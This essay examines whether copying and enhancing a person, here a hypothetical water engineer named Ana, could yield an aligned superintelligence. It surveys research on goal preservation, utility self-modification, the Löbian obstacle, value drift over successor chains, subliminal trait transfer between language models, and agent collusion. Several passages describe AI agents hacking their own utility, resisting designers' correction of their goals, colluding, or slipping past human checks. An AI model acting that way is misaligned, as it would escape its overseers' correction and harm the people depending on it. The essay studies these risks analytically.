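Bostrom calls the plan to start from a person "augmentation." *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists it as one of several ways to give a powerful system acceptable motives. Bostrom thinks augmentation becomes more attractive the less hope one has for the alternatives. He also thinks engineers may have little choice, because augmentation is available only if superintelligence is developed from people.

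The plan requires intelligence and values to be separable, and Bostrom argues that they are. By intelligence he means roughly skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and he holds that a skilled mind could in principle have nearly any goal. Alignment researchers usually cite this claim, the orthogonality thesis, as a warning that a brilliant AI might care only about paperclips. It is also good news for Ana, because a brilliant mind could care about clean water and one particular boy.

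The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that making an existing brain more intelligent would leave its goals unchanged. Some philosophers also reject the thesis. David Hume thought that people couldn't work out what to want by reason alone, but Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, enhancement would push Ana's values towards the correct ones. The city might welcome that, but her son might not if the correct values didn't allow her to favour him over other people.

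Ana's own motives are a better reason for optimism. If an engineer offers her an upgrade that would leave her indifferent to her son, she will refuse because she cares about him now. A more intelligent Ana should be better at spotting such dangers, and could insist on small changes with a pause after each one. An AI built from scratch would have the same motive to guard its goals, which is frightening if the goals are bad, but Ana would be guarding values worth keeping.

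This motive only works against changes she can foresee, and people tend to underestimate how much they will change. It also leads her to protect whatever values she has at the time, including mistaken ones.

Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, raises two further objections: repeated enhancement may exaggerate an existing flaw, and the process itself might corrupt a good person. His example is a super-rational human who decides that nobody should ever have been born and that human annihilation would be the best outcome.

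That last case is hard to classify. If a fault in her new cortex made Ana believe this, the enhancement damaged her. But she might also have reached the belief by reasoning correctly from her hatred of suffering, in which case she has kept at least one of her values, even though the people of the port would still be dead.

### Why she might not

Ana's values depend on concepts, and a much more intelligent mind may replace those concepts. The meaning of death used to be clear because the heart, breathing and brain stopped at about the same time. Then hospitals got ventilators, which could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting people as dead if their brains had permanently stopped working. A doctor who had sworn never to kill a patient now had to decide whether the oath covered such patients, and wanting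 to keep the oath didn't settle the question. Most countries adopted some version of the new definition, but some families and religious groups still reject it.

People had decades to argue about that one word, but an enhanced Ana might find that a dozen of her words, including "harm", "consent" and "mine", stop having a clear meaning within a year.

Many of her good habits also depend on her limits. Ana tactfully softens bad news and picks a sensible moment for it, and since she can't predict people very well, this is only good manners. An enhanced branch might be able to predict how her supervisor would react to each of a thousand phrasings and choose the one that would get him to agree to anything. The branch would be following the same rule as Ana and could honestly say she was being tactful, but he would call it manipulation if he knew. Ana never needed a rule to separate tact from manipulation,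 because she could never predict people well enough to manipulate them this way.

Something similar may be true of Ana's honesty. If she tells the truth partly because she blushes when she lies, an emulation with full control of its voice and face would have one fewer reason to be honest. Ana may have plenty of other reasons, but nobody, including her, has been able to find out.

Power adds to this. A person who depends on colleagues hears from them when she is wrong and has to keep them on her side. A branch who is right much more often than anyone around her will be corrected less often, first because people defer to her and later because they can't tell when she is wrong. Without becoming cruel, she could become a little more certain each month, though she used to repeat every measurement at work.

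None of this shows that a smarter person must lose her values. Ordinary people stretch old concepts to cover new cases all the time and mostly remain recognisable. But the orthogonality thesis and Ana's wish to protect what she loves aren't enough to ensure she keeps her values, because she can guard a value only as long as she can tell what would count as keeping it.

### Three branches and the word "person"

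Ana has always tried to be kind to persons. If anyone had asked her what a person was, she would have said "people", and for forty-six years she didn't need a more precise definition.

Ana's three enhanced branches have to decide whether partial emulations, copies that run for an hour, and pigs count as persons. They also know far more than Ana about how feeling and planning develop in a brain. All three agree that "person" has no sharp boundary, but they settle the question differently.

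Wide Ana decides that what matters is whether a being can suffer, not where the boundary lies, so she gives up meat and spends part of the pipe budget on the pigs at the city's slaughterhouse. Graded Ana gives each being a weight according to how much it can remember, plan and feel. This seems fair to her, but Ana's father has advanced dementia, and his care home moves down the list for new water filters. Narrow Ana thinks that a vague word needs a firm convention, so she counts every living human and every full emulation that runs for at least a day. This excludes the hour-long copies that do most of her work.

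| Branch | Same verdicts as Ana now | Same verdicts after reflection | Ana approves beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide Ana | Mostly, but not about ham or the budget | Plausible, since Ana already doubts that she should eat meat | Of giving up meat, probably; of the spending, perhaps not |
| Graded Ana | No, because of her father | Possible | No |
| Narrow Ana | Yes, wherever Ana has a view | Possible | Only if nobody mentions the hour-long copies |

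Narrow Ana does best on present verdicts because she agrees with Ana about everybody Ana has ever met. This should make the laboratory uneasy, because she differs only on beings Ana has never had to think about, and her convention about those beings happens to suit her employer.

Reflection doesn't settle the disagreement between the branches, and part of it may come from where they have been living, as Wyeth would expect. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* gives a big role to people's competition for status. Wide Ana has colleagues who admire compassion, while Narrow Ana works where everyone uses hour-long copies and would think her odd for objecting. The laboratory could swap their surroundings and see whether their conclusions changed to match. If they did, there would be little reason to regard either conclusion as what Ana really valued.

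It could be tempting to let the cleverest branch decide, but the three may be equally clever, and they don't disagree about any fact.

It is still worth asking Ana, even though she can't follow Graded Ana's arguments, which might run to four hundred pages and use ideas that Ana has no way to learn. The laboratory can show her the consequences instead, and she can understand that her father's care home will get its filters last. If she says no to that, Graded Ana should have to persuade somebody other than herself before she changes the list.

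## Keeping values through a chain of successors

Graded Ana won't be the last version. If she can write four hundred pages that Ana can't follow, she can probably improve the methods that made her, and the next version can improve them again. The chain could run to hundreds of versions, and Ana would have a real conversation with only the first few. After that, the laboratory has to rely on each version wanting to pass on its values intact.

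### The pill that Gandhi refuses

There is a well-known argument that a copied and enhanced person would want to keep their values. Omohundro (2008) claims in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals from change unless somebody deliberately prevents it. A system chooses whatever it expects to serve its current goals. A later version with different goals would serve them worse, so the system has a reason not to become that version.

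Alignment researchers often explain this with a thought experiment about Gandhi. Somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what it does and refuses, because he doesn't want anyone killed and expects that he would kill if he took it. It makes no difference that he would be perfectly happy with his new desires.

The pill is an easy case because Gandhi has no desire to take it. Ana likes ham but feels guilty about eating it. An upgrade could make her more consistent by removing either the guilt or the taste for ham. According to the argument, she should protect her goals, but she would first have to decide which of the two is the goal and which is the nuisance. Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. This might change little in a chess program, but Ana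 would have to settle dozens of conflicts like the one about ham, which could change her more than a pill would.

People would also gladly remove some of their concerns. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* gives the example of someone with a pollen allergy, who has to care about pollen because sneezing interrupts their thoughts. A drug that ended this concern wouldn't threaten anyone's character. The essay asks whether our willingness to remove a concern is a good guide to whether it matters morally. Ana's case suggests that it isn't a very good guide. After a bad week with her department, she might think of her stubbornness about lead readings as a sort of allergy and ask for a drug to remove it.

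Some people want their values to change. Ana knew at thirty that having a baby would change what she cared about, and she had one partly because she wanted to become somebody who loved a child. People emigrate, go to university and join religious orders for similar reasons. An agent that put protecting its present goals above everything else would do none of these things.

Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems will want to modify their goals. An emulation could easily become one, because it needs somebody to pay for its computers. If the operators threaten to switch off Ana's successor unless it becomes a little less fussy about publishing, it may reasonably agree, since a version with most of her values will do more for the river than no version. The operators could repeat the threat at the next upgrade.

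### When an agent leaves its own goals alone

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when the argument holds. At each time step, their agent picks an ordinary action and also picks the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that it will use from then on. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. Whether the argument holds depends on how the agent evaluates its own future, and the paper compares three ways of doing so.

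A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. So it should rewrite the function to give every situation a 1, which gives it the highest possible total, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. In the paper's example, a program that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. It sets its own utility to 1 forever. After that it has no more reason to play chess, though it might have reason to stop anyone from changing the function back.

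An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may wreck itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent also keeps its current utility function, and it correctly predicts how the modified version will behave. It values an action $a$ after a history $h$ as

$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi'}(h')\,\right]$$

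Here $h'$ is the history once the world has responded, $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function, and $\pi'$ is the policy that $a$ puts in charge next. $V_t^{\pi'}(h')$ is the value of letting that policy take over, still measured by $u_t$. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first version chooses optimally by this measure, every later version will also act optimally by the first version's utility function. The chess program keeps its goals because it predicts that its contented successor would lose games.

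*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that choose however they like between equally good options, so it rules out harmful changes made on a whim.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every modification will do, that it optimises perfectly, and that its first utility function is worth keeping. The guarantee covers only the actions the agent chooses, so a later version might behave badly after something that no version would have done on purpose. Everitt and colleagues say the next assumption to relax is the first one, that the agent knows what every modification will do. This assumption also fails most obviously for Ana, since nobody knows what a piece of new cortex would do to her.

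Ana is probably a mix of all three agents. She is realistic when she thinks about her son, and ignorant when she expects an upgrade to change her less than it will. After a hard year, she might be tempted by an upgrade that would make her content with the river as it is.

Making her fully realistic would create its own problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers when they try to correct a mistake in its goals. If its goals are supposed to change as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Ana suspects that she will one day be persuaded to give up meat. A realistic agent with her present tastes would foresee this and avoid the persuasion. So the theorem protects her present verdicts at the expense of the ones she would reach on reflection. The obvious fix is to make "whatever I would conclude after reflecting" the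 goal from the start, so that learning no longer changes it. But then somebody has to specify the reflection, and Christiano's 2012 proposal ran into trouble at that step.

### Why a proof of safety is hard to find

Even a realistic agent has to know that its successor is safe. Suppose First and Second are two enhanced versions of Ana, and First is deciding whether to put Second in charge. First can't check Second's decisions one by one in advance, because if she could predict them all, Second wouldn't be any cleverer than she is. She needs a general reason to trust Second, and the most secure kind would be a mathematical proof.

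Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, that the most natural proof doesn't work. ("Tiling" means that a property repeats from one version to the next, like a pattern on a floor.) First and Second both follow the rule that they act only when they have proved, from a shared set of axioms $T$, that the action is safe. First would like to argue like this:

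1. Second will act only if she has proved from $T$ that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So everything Second does will be safe.

The argument sounds fine, and a person watching from outside might well accept it. But First has to carry it out inside $T$, and $T$ can't establish the second step. Löb's theorem says that for any statement $S$,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \big(\text{“if } T \text{ proves } S, \text{ then } S\text{”}\big), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S$$

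$T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$" only if it can also prove $S$ itself. Suppose $S$ is "0 = 1". If $T$ could prove "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could combine this with the fact that 0 isn't 1 to prove that it never proves 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can have. Löb's theorem extends this limit to every statement that $T$ can't prove.

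First would therefore have to prove in advance that each of Second's actions is safe, without knowing what those actions will be. She could give Second a weaker set of axioms, which she can prove reliable using her own. But Second would then have to give Third an even weaker set, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Some researchers doubt that the obstacle matters much in practice. They point out that programmers already verify complicated software, and that First could choose a successor that is easy to check. The reply is that this works for Second but not for the millionth version, whose design rests on principles nobody has discovered yet. First can trust that version only by trusting the process that leads to it, which is the kind of trust that Löb's theorem blocks. Careful human judgement is probably good enough for a handful of upgrades. But if an emulation makes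 a billion small changes to itself and wants a 99% chance that none of them ruins its values, each change can carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion.

Later work has mostly avoided the obstacle rather than removing it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. They sketch some positive results for such agents. In their terms, one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance.

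Their first theorem is about an agent that starts by choosing a complete plan, with a response to every possible observation. They assume that a plan's payoff depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan leads to the same behaviour without the rewriting and scores just as well, so the agent never does better by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settled everything at the start has no later decisions to trust.

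The second theorem lets the agent decide one step at a time, which is more like Ana. But such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. The theorem has to assume that such failures don't happen, and they say that the agent's trust in itself then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also try weaker assumptions, and call all their results mathematical sketches that are a long way from giving practical advice. Their definition doesn't require the shared values to be good, so a ruthless version could fully trust a ruthless successor.

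In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth accepts that emulations will eventually have to solve some form of this problem. He guesses that human minds use extra computing power much less effectively than ordinary AI systems do, so emulations that never redesigned themselves would fall behind. He hopes emulations could work on the problem at, say, a hundred times the present speed while the rest of the world paused more dangerous research. If early emulations run at only five times human speed, the pause would have to be twenty times as long.

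### Approval by the last version or by the first

Without a proof, somebody has to examine each new version and decide whether to approve it. Each version could approve the next, or the laboratory could compare every version with the original Ana.

The first rule should keep growth gradual. If each version approves only successors that it can roughly understand and whose values look like its own, the laboratory can't replace Ana overnight with something she couldn't talk to. But the rule limits only the size of each step, so many small steps could still produce a successor very different from her.

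We can picture Ana's values as an arrow whose direction stands for what she wants. The angle between two arrows then shows how far two versions of her disagree. Nobody can measure such an angle, and real values surely don't reduce to one, but the picture lets us put numbers on the disagreement. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. If each upgrade turns the arrow by 5 degrees, two neighbouring versions score $\cos 5^\circ \approx 0.996$, so each would be happy to approve the next.

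If every upgrade turns the arrow the same way, the eighteenth version is at 90 degrees to Ana, and the thirty-sixth points in the opposite direction. If each upgrade turns it in a random direction, the drift is much slower. With many dimensions to turn in, a new turn will usually be close to a right angle with all the earlier ones, so it neither adds to them nor cancels them much. After $n$ upgrades the angle $\theta_n$ is roughly given by

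$$\cos\theta_n \approx (\cos 5^\circ)^n$$

which comes to 21 degrees after 18 upgrades and 47 degrees after 100.

We might expect random turning from unrelated engineering mistakes. Steady turning needs a consistent bias, such as operators who always prefer the more agreeable of two candidates, or a test that always misses the same fault. Steady turning seems quite likely, because laboratories tend to keep using a test they like, and each new version will have been accepted because it suited that test.

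A version that cared about staying close to Ana could also correct some of the drift. If each version undid a tenth of the distance that had built up, random turns of 5 degrees would level off at about 11 degrees from the original instead of continuing to grow. Turns of 5 degrees that all went in the same direction would still carry the chain to 50 degrees before the corrections balanced them. A version also has to know what Ana's values were to move back towards them, and it can't learn that by looking at its immediate parent.

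This favours the second rule. If the laboratory rejects any version more than 30 degrees from Ana, it stops a steady drift after six upgrades and a random drift after about 38, even though it could never have detected the difference between one version and the next.

Comparing every version with Ana also has drawbacks. Wide Ana gave up meat for reasons that Ana already half accepts, yet a strict comparison would count this against Wide Ana. Ana herself will also change over time and eventually die. Her recorded answers won't change, but they cover only the questions somebody thought to ask. The laboratory could instead have her first emulation judge each new version, waking her from the same saved state each time so that she stays the same. But by the fiftieth upgrade, she would need a long briefing to understand what she was judging, and probably only the forty-ninth version would be capable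 of writing it.

The laboratory should use both rules because they catch different faults. A version's immediate parent can best follow how it thinks. Ana, or her saved emulation, can look at what the version proposes to do to people, and should be able to refuse without having to win the argument. This means some good changes will have to wait until a version can explain them to Ana, who tests water for a living.

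### The odds over a hundred upgrades

Values might also survive most upgrades perfectly and then be badly damaged by one. If each upgrade has a 99% chance of doing no serious harm, and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through a hundred of them is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A checker helps a great deal. Suppose it catches 90% of the unsafe upgrades and passes all the safe ones, and the engineers try again after each rejection. Of every 1,000 attempts, 990 are safe and pass, nine are unsafe and get caught, and one is unsafe but passes. An upgrade that passes is therefore safe with probability 990/991, or about 99.9%, and the chance of a hundred safe upgrades in a row rises to about 90%.

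That figure assumes the checker stays as good as it was on the first day. If the share of bad upgrades it catches falls steadily from 90% to zero over the hundred upgrades, the chance of getting through drops to about 57%. When each version checks the next, some decline is hard to avoid, because the checker is a product of the chain. A version that no longer minds hiding a lead reading won't see the same indifference in its successor as a fault.

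*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) describes a similar decline in a mathematical model of AI agents that improve by scoring their own work. In the model, the agreement between an agent's internal score and the true one falls in proportion to how much the agent changes itself. Once agreement gets too low, the agent can no longer count on its changes being improvements. The paper introduces this decline as a heuristic and doesn't measure it, but it sensibly suggests refreshing the checker from outside with new human data, stronger teachers or richer ways of verifying answers. In Ana's case no stronger teacher exists, so the laboratory would have to go back to people.

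The assumption that the risks are independent could be wrong in either direction. If all the upgrades use the same basic method, they may all be safe or all share one flaw. The chance of getting through them all could then be much better than 37%, though nobody would have reason to feel safer. But retrying becomes more dangerous if the engineers learn from each rejection how to satisfy the checker.

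### What passes from one AI model to the next

Nobody can watch a copied person go through a hundred upgrades, but researchers have studied what language models inherit when they are trained on the output of other models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says the cat.

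Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and they gave a mathematical reason to expect it. Under certain conditions, training a model to match the outputs of another model with the same starting point makes it more like that model overall, including in ways unrelated to those outputs.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the kinship between teacher and student matters. They used small open models, mostly with 160 million parameters, whose starting weights and training data are public, and varied what the two had in common. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than *every* control student did, and recorded how much its preference had risen in those cases.

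| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

So traits can pass between models with different origins, but far more gets through when the models share one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent between models with the same origin, and cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

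Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it depended heavily on the surrounding text. One student that normally mentioned wolves 9% of the time did so 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training, but only 13% of the time without them. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained a whole model, though a much smaller one. The safest reading is that hidden inheritance is real but inconsistent, and that a test in the wrong setting can miss it.

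This evidence is directly relevant to behavioural copies, and to any successor that Ana's branches train from their own work. If they train one on ten years of their pump readings, it might pick up some of their concern for the people at the taps, even if no one wrote that concern down. It might equally pick up their blind spot about Ana's son, and no one could find that by reading the data. A successor with a new design would inherit much less of either. The evidence has little relevance to an emulation that edits its own brain model, because that isn't one network learning to match another. It also may not extend to values like the one that lost Ana her promotion, because having a favourite animal requires no sacrifice.

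Two further results should worry anyone who plans to test a version and then trust its successors. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on invented documents to make them like bears. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers liked bears about as much as before, but their students picked up substantially less of the preference. Two versions of Ana could therefore do equally well on the laboratory's tests and have successors with quite different values. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tracked 30 colour preferences and found that a teacher's preference for one colour could appear in the student as a preference for another. A laboratory that tested only for the trait it was worried about would miss this.

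Something similar happens with ability. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that rewrite their own code, and found that an agent's score on programming tests doesn't match its potential for producing better descendants. They therefore judged each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. A laboratory could likewise judge a version partly by what its successors care about, but it would have to build and confine some of those successors before it knew whether building them was safe.

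### Agents that change while they work

A model's behaviour can also shift without retraining. *Agent Drift* (2026) discusses groups of language-model agents that depart from their users' intentions over long interactions, although their weights never change. It suggests that the agents in effect modify themselves through their shared memory, because each reads what the others have written and adds to it. Freezing Ana's connections might therefore not stop her values from drifting, since they could still change through her own notes if she read them each morning.

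*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that an agent which is perfectly aligned when its developers release it may not stay aligned if it keeps adapting to what works. In one simulated run, three agents began cautiously but joined in after seeing others profit from colluding in the first round. By the third round, every agent was colluding. It isn't clear that anything like a value changed, since the agents may have just copied a winning strategy. People do this too, and it can do harm even if their values stay the same. If a city's water testers all learned to keep quiet about problems, residents would still be at risk, even if the testers still cared.

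*SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index to detect this kind of change in systems that improve themselves. The index combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's output. The paper reports that, on three kinds of benchmark task, the full method let quality improve while the system kept to its constraints. An index like this would probably rise if Ana's successor began to write strange reports. It might also rise if she merely learned to write better ones, and it would hardly change if she wrote a hundred reports in her usual style but left one reading out of the last.

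None of these studies follows a model's values through anything like a hundred generations. A laboratory could do that with small language models before trying anything on Ana. It would give the first model a set of preferences, have each version train the next, and compare every version with both its parent and the first model. This wouldn't show how far the values of Ana's successors would be from hers, but it would show whether values in such chains tend to wander or to change steadily in one direction.

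## Choosing whose mind to copy and whether to start from a person

Suppose the laboratory preserves Ana's values perfectly, and her hundredth successor can outthink every government. The police then arrest Ana's son for a hit-and-run. Ana might lie about where he was that night, and the police would probably catch her. The successor loves him just as much, and it could alter the camera footage, ruin the witness and choose the next police chief. The city is in danger because the successor has Ana's values and far more power than she had.

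### Having human values and caring about humans

Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, argues that people overlook this danger because they assume that anyone with human values must be aligned with humanity. Stalin had human desires, but they didn't benefit the citizens of his country. Most people want food, safety and admiration for themselves. Wanting whatever is best for other people is unusual enough to have its own name, love. Dearnaley also cites the invention of locks as evidence that humans are not aligned with one another.

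He grants that most people have a conscience, which makes them less dangerous than an AI that cares only about paperclips. But by his definition, a truly aligned agent has no selfish desires and wants to survive only so that it can keep helping. Even very good parents don't meet that standard, and cities have never needed their officials to meet it. Ana's city can trust her with its water because it can check her samples, overrule her or dismiss her, and it couldn't do any of that to a powerful enough copy.

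Dearnaley doesn't believe an emulated tyrant would be content with a virtual palace full of virtual servants. Tyrants also want obedience, the admiration of near-equals and palaces for relatives who still have bodies. They almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. He expects emulations to race to upgrade themselves, and everyone but the winner to do badly, including most of the other emulations.

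Dearnaley's remedy is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation. Engineers would have to align that AI first, so the laboratory couldn't use emulation to get an aligned AI. If he is right, the laboratory has little safety reason to copy Ana, because it would already need a superintelligence it could trust. A commenter on his post replies that humanity might stall on aligning AI and have to settle for an emulation that engineers edit, monitor and control. The commenter admits this is dystopian but would accept it if human survival depended on it. Ana's emulation would then be treated much as OpenMind treated Emma, and the city would depend on the engineers' values as well as hers.

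### Whom to upload first

Choosing the original carefully should reduce the danger. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like, and look for lessons in how institutions have picked astronauts, judges and DNA donors. They would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65 and exclude people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They would also exclude the research team and its relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

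The ideal candidate has been happy for a long time, is friendly and charitable, and cares more about everyone's welfare than about power or tradition. Feygin and colleagues rate the ability to find new problems above the ability to solve them, which they think software can supply more easily. They would advertise as widely as possible and make the questionnaires a little long and tedious, to put off people who weren't serious. The finalists would then live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see how they behave day to day.

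Ana would do well on most of this, but the list also favours people who are passive and averse to conflict. She fought her department over the lead readings, so she might lose her place to a pleasant colleague who kept quiet about them. Tedious forms also do little to keep out people who want power, since those people have the most to gain by filling them in. And the finalists would know that the researchers were watching them.

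A candidate who cares little about tradition is also unlike a large part of humanity. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, raises a similar problem in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, where Wyeth suggests selecting the first people for philosophical competence. Dai thinks such competence goes with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented and many people would oppose the project. Feygin and colleagues want candidates from many ethnic and cultural backgrounds, partly because people may more easily accept an emulation that shares their language and customs. But ten candidates from ten countries who had all passed the same test of values could still agree on matters that other people disagree about.

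Somebody also has to choose the test. Feygin and colleagues advise against a popular election. They think elections may work for presidents because other institutions limit a president's power. The same reasoning counts against letting a committee choose, unless something would also limit the emulation's power.

### One person, a group or everyone

Copying only one person is the simplest choice and the most dangerous, because nobody of similar ability could restrain her. Feygin and colleagues would rather upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, so that the others could contain one who behaved badly. Wyeth's proposal to copy more than ten people also relies on numbers for safety.

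Some rough arithmetic shows what a group can do. Suppose 3% of candidates would abuse great power, and the laboratory picks ten at random. The chance that at least one is dangerous is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

With a hundred people, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to about 95%. But the chance that six or more of the first ten are dangerous is only about one in seven million. So a larger group is almost certain to contain somebody dangerous but very unlikely to have a dangerous majority. If the selection process attracted people who want power, so that 30% of candidates were dangerous, the chance that six or more of the ten would be dangerous would be about 5%.

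A majority of decent emulations is useful only if it can overpower the minority. Nine people can usually stop a tenth person, but nine emulations might not stop one who had secretly obtained faster computers, or who had upgraded herself while the others were still debating whether upgrades were safe. The laboratory would have to choose the emulations well and also keep their power roughly equal, and equal power gets harder to enforce once some emulations understand the computers better than the operators do.

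Wei Dai asks why the first emulations would upload anybody else once they had power. Wyeth says he can't guarantee that they would, but that if he were one of the first, he would probably upload many rationalists (members of the online community where he posts) in the second batch, and wouldn't take sole control. He may well mean it, but everyone outside that community would have to rely on the word of one candidate who would probably upload people like himself next.

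Wei Dai also fears what a cruel person might do with the resources of stars or galaxies. Wyeth shares that fear and thinks good government could prevent such cruelty, though he admits that humanity's record is poor, since countries with laws against animal cruelty also have factory farms. They disagree more about waste. Wei Dai worries that even a harmless person might use those resources badly, but if everyone survives, Wyeth isn't much troubled by losing 10 or 20% of what the future could hold.

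The first group of people to be copied would be small, because copying everyone at once, which would avoid the problem of selection, is far out of reach. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that estimated how fast an emulation could run, uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. If each emulation needs 20,000 of them, they could run 5,000 people in total, or about one in every 1.6 million. With 1% of the chips, the number falls to 50.

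### Whether an aligned AI must contain a copy

A laboratory could avoid choosing whom to copy by training an AI from scratch. Wyeth doubts that this can produce an AI fully aligned with anyone. His claim of "weak upload necessity" is that building an agent smarter than Ana and aligned with her is very hard in practice unless the agent is built, knowingly or not, around an emulation of her. The strong version is that any perfectly aligned successor must be an emulation. Wyeth finds even the strong version plausible, and he is more confident that a copy is necessary than that it would be loyal.

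Wyeth's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to serve someone whose goals it has to infer from their behaviour. A rough model of Ana is enough at first, but as the AI takes on more kinds of work, it has to predict what she would want in more situations, so the model grows. It may never need details such as how she moves her wrist when flossing, but Wyeth thinks it might eventually need to run a full emulation of her, in which case aligning the AI with Ana would amount to uploading her gradually.

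He knows of no airtight argument for or against this. He would like to see a theorem that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves. Such a theorem would support his view less than it seems, because a model can be much simpler than an emulation. His other reason is that many smart people have looked for a convincing alignment plan, and uploading is the only one he has seen. The lack of other plans is a good reason to worry about alignment, but it could also mean that the problem is hard and the field is young.

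Parents look like a counterexample. When Ana's son was two, she was far more capable than he was, and she looked after him without being a copy of him. Wyeth answers that parents partly create the agreement by teaching children what to value, and that children want their parents' approval. If an AI taught Ana to want whatever it planned to do, their agreement would be no use to her. But Ana also pulled her son away from hot stoves and saved for his education, which required knowing much less about him than an emulation would contain.

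Wyeth counts friendship as evidence for his view, because he thinks friends are close to the extent that they simulate each other in detail. Ana's oldest friend could have predicted that Ana would publish the lead readings, but she couldn't predict Ana's next sentence, and she phones Ana when she doesn't know what Ana wants. If such limited prediction counts as simulation, upload necessity becomes easier to defend but no longer implies that anybody has to copy a whole mind.

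Wyeth already accepts selfless altruists as a possible exception. He also discusses a superintelligence locked in a box that only proves theorems, with a separate program to check each proof. It could be useful to Ana without knowing anything about her. Wyeth thinks it might still attack the checker, or mislead people by choosing which proofs to withhold, and he doesn't see how to extend the method to less exact subjects than mathematics.

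These cases suggest that how closely an AI must resemble Ana depends on what people expect of it. It may have to be nearly a copy of her to decide every question exactly as she would. It probably needs to resemble her much less if it only has to leave her alive and free and keep lead out of the water, which would satisfy most of the city.

### What one emulation would cost

The 2026 memo puts the cost of a single emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. Memory determines most of this. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a model that can learn has to store the state of each one. At roughly 20 bytes per synapse and 80 gigabytes per chip, the number of chips is

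$$\frac{170 \times 10^{12} \times 20}{80 \times 10^{9}} \approx 42{,}500$$

The lower estimates come from deleting weak synapses. At the memo's price of $2 per chip per hour, the cases work out like this:

| Synapses deleted | Memory needed (petabytes) | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

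The usual figure of $40,000 an hour therefore assumes that engineers can discard many of Ana's weakest synapses. According to the memo, nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations. If her unease about hiding bad results depends on many weak connections, discarding them may make the copy less scrupulous.

An hour of her thinking at top speed costs $8,000, about forty times the price of an hour of a senior professional's. The 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model. On these numbers, nobody would choose an emulation for ordinary work, so the case for one has to be that it is a particular trustworthy person.

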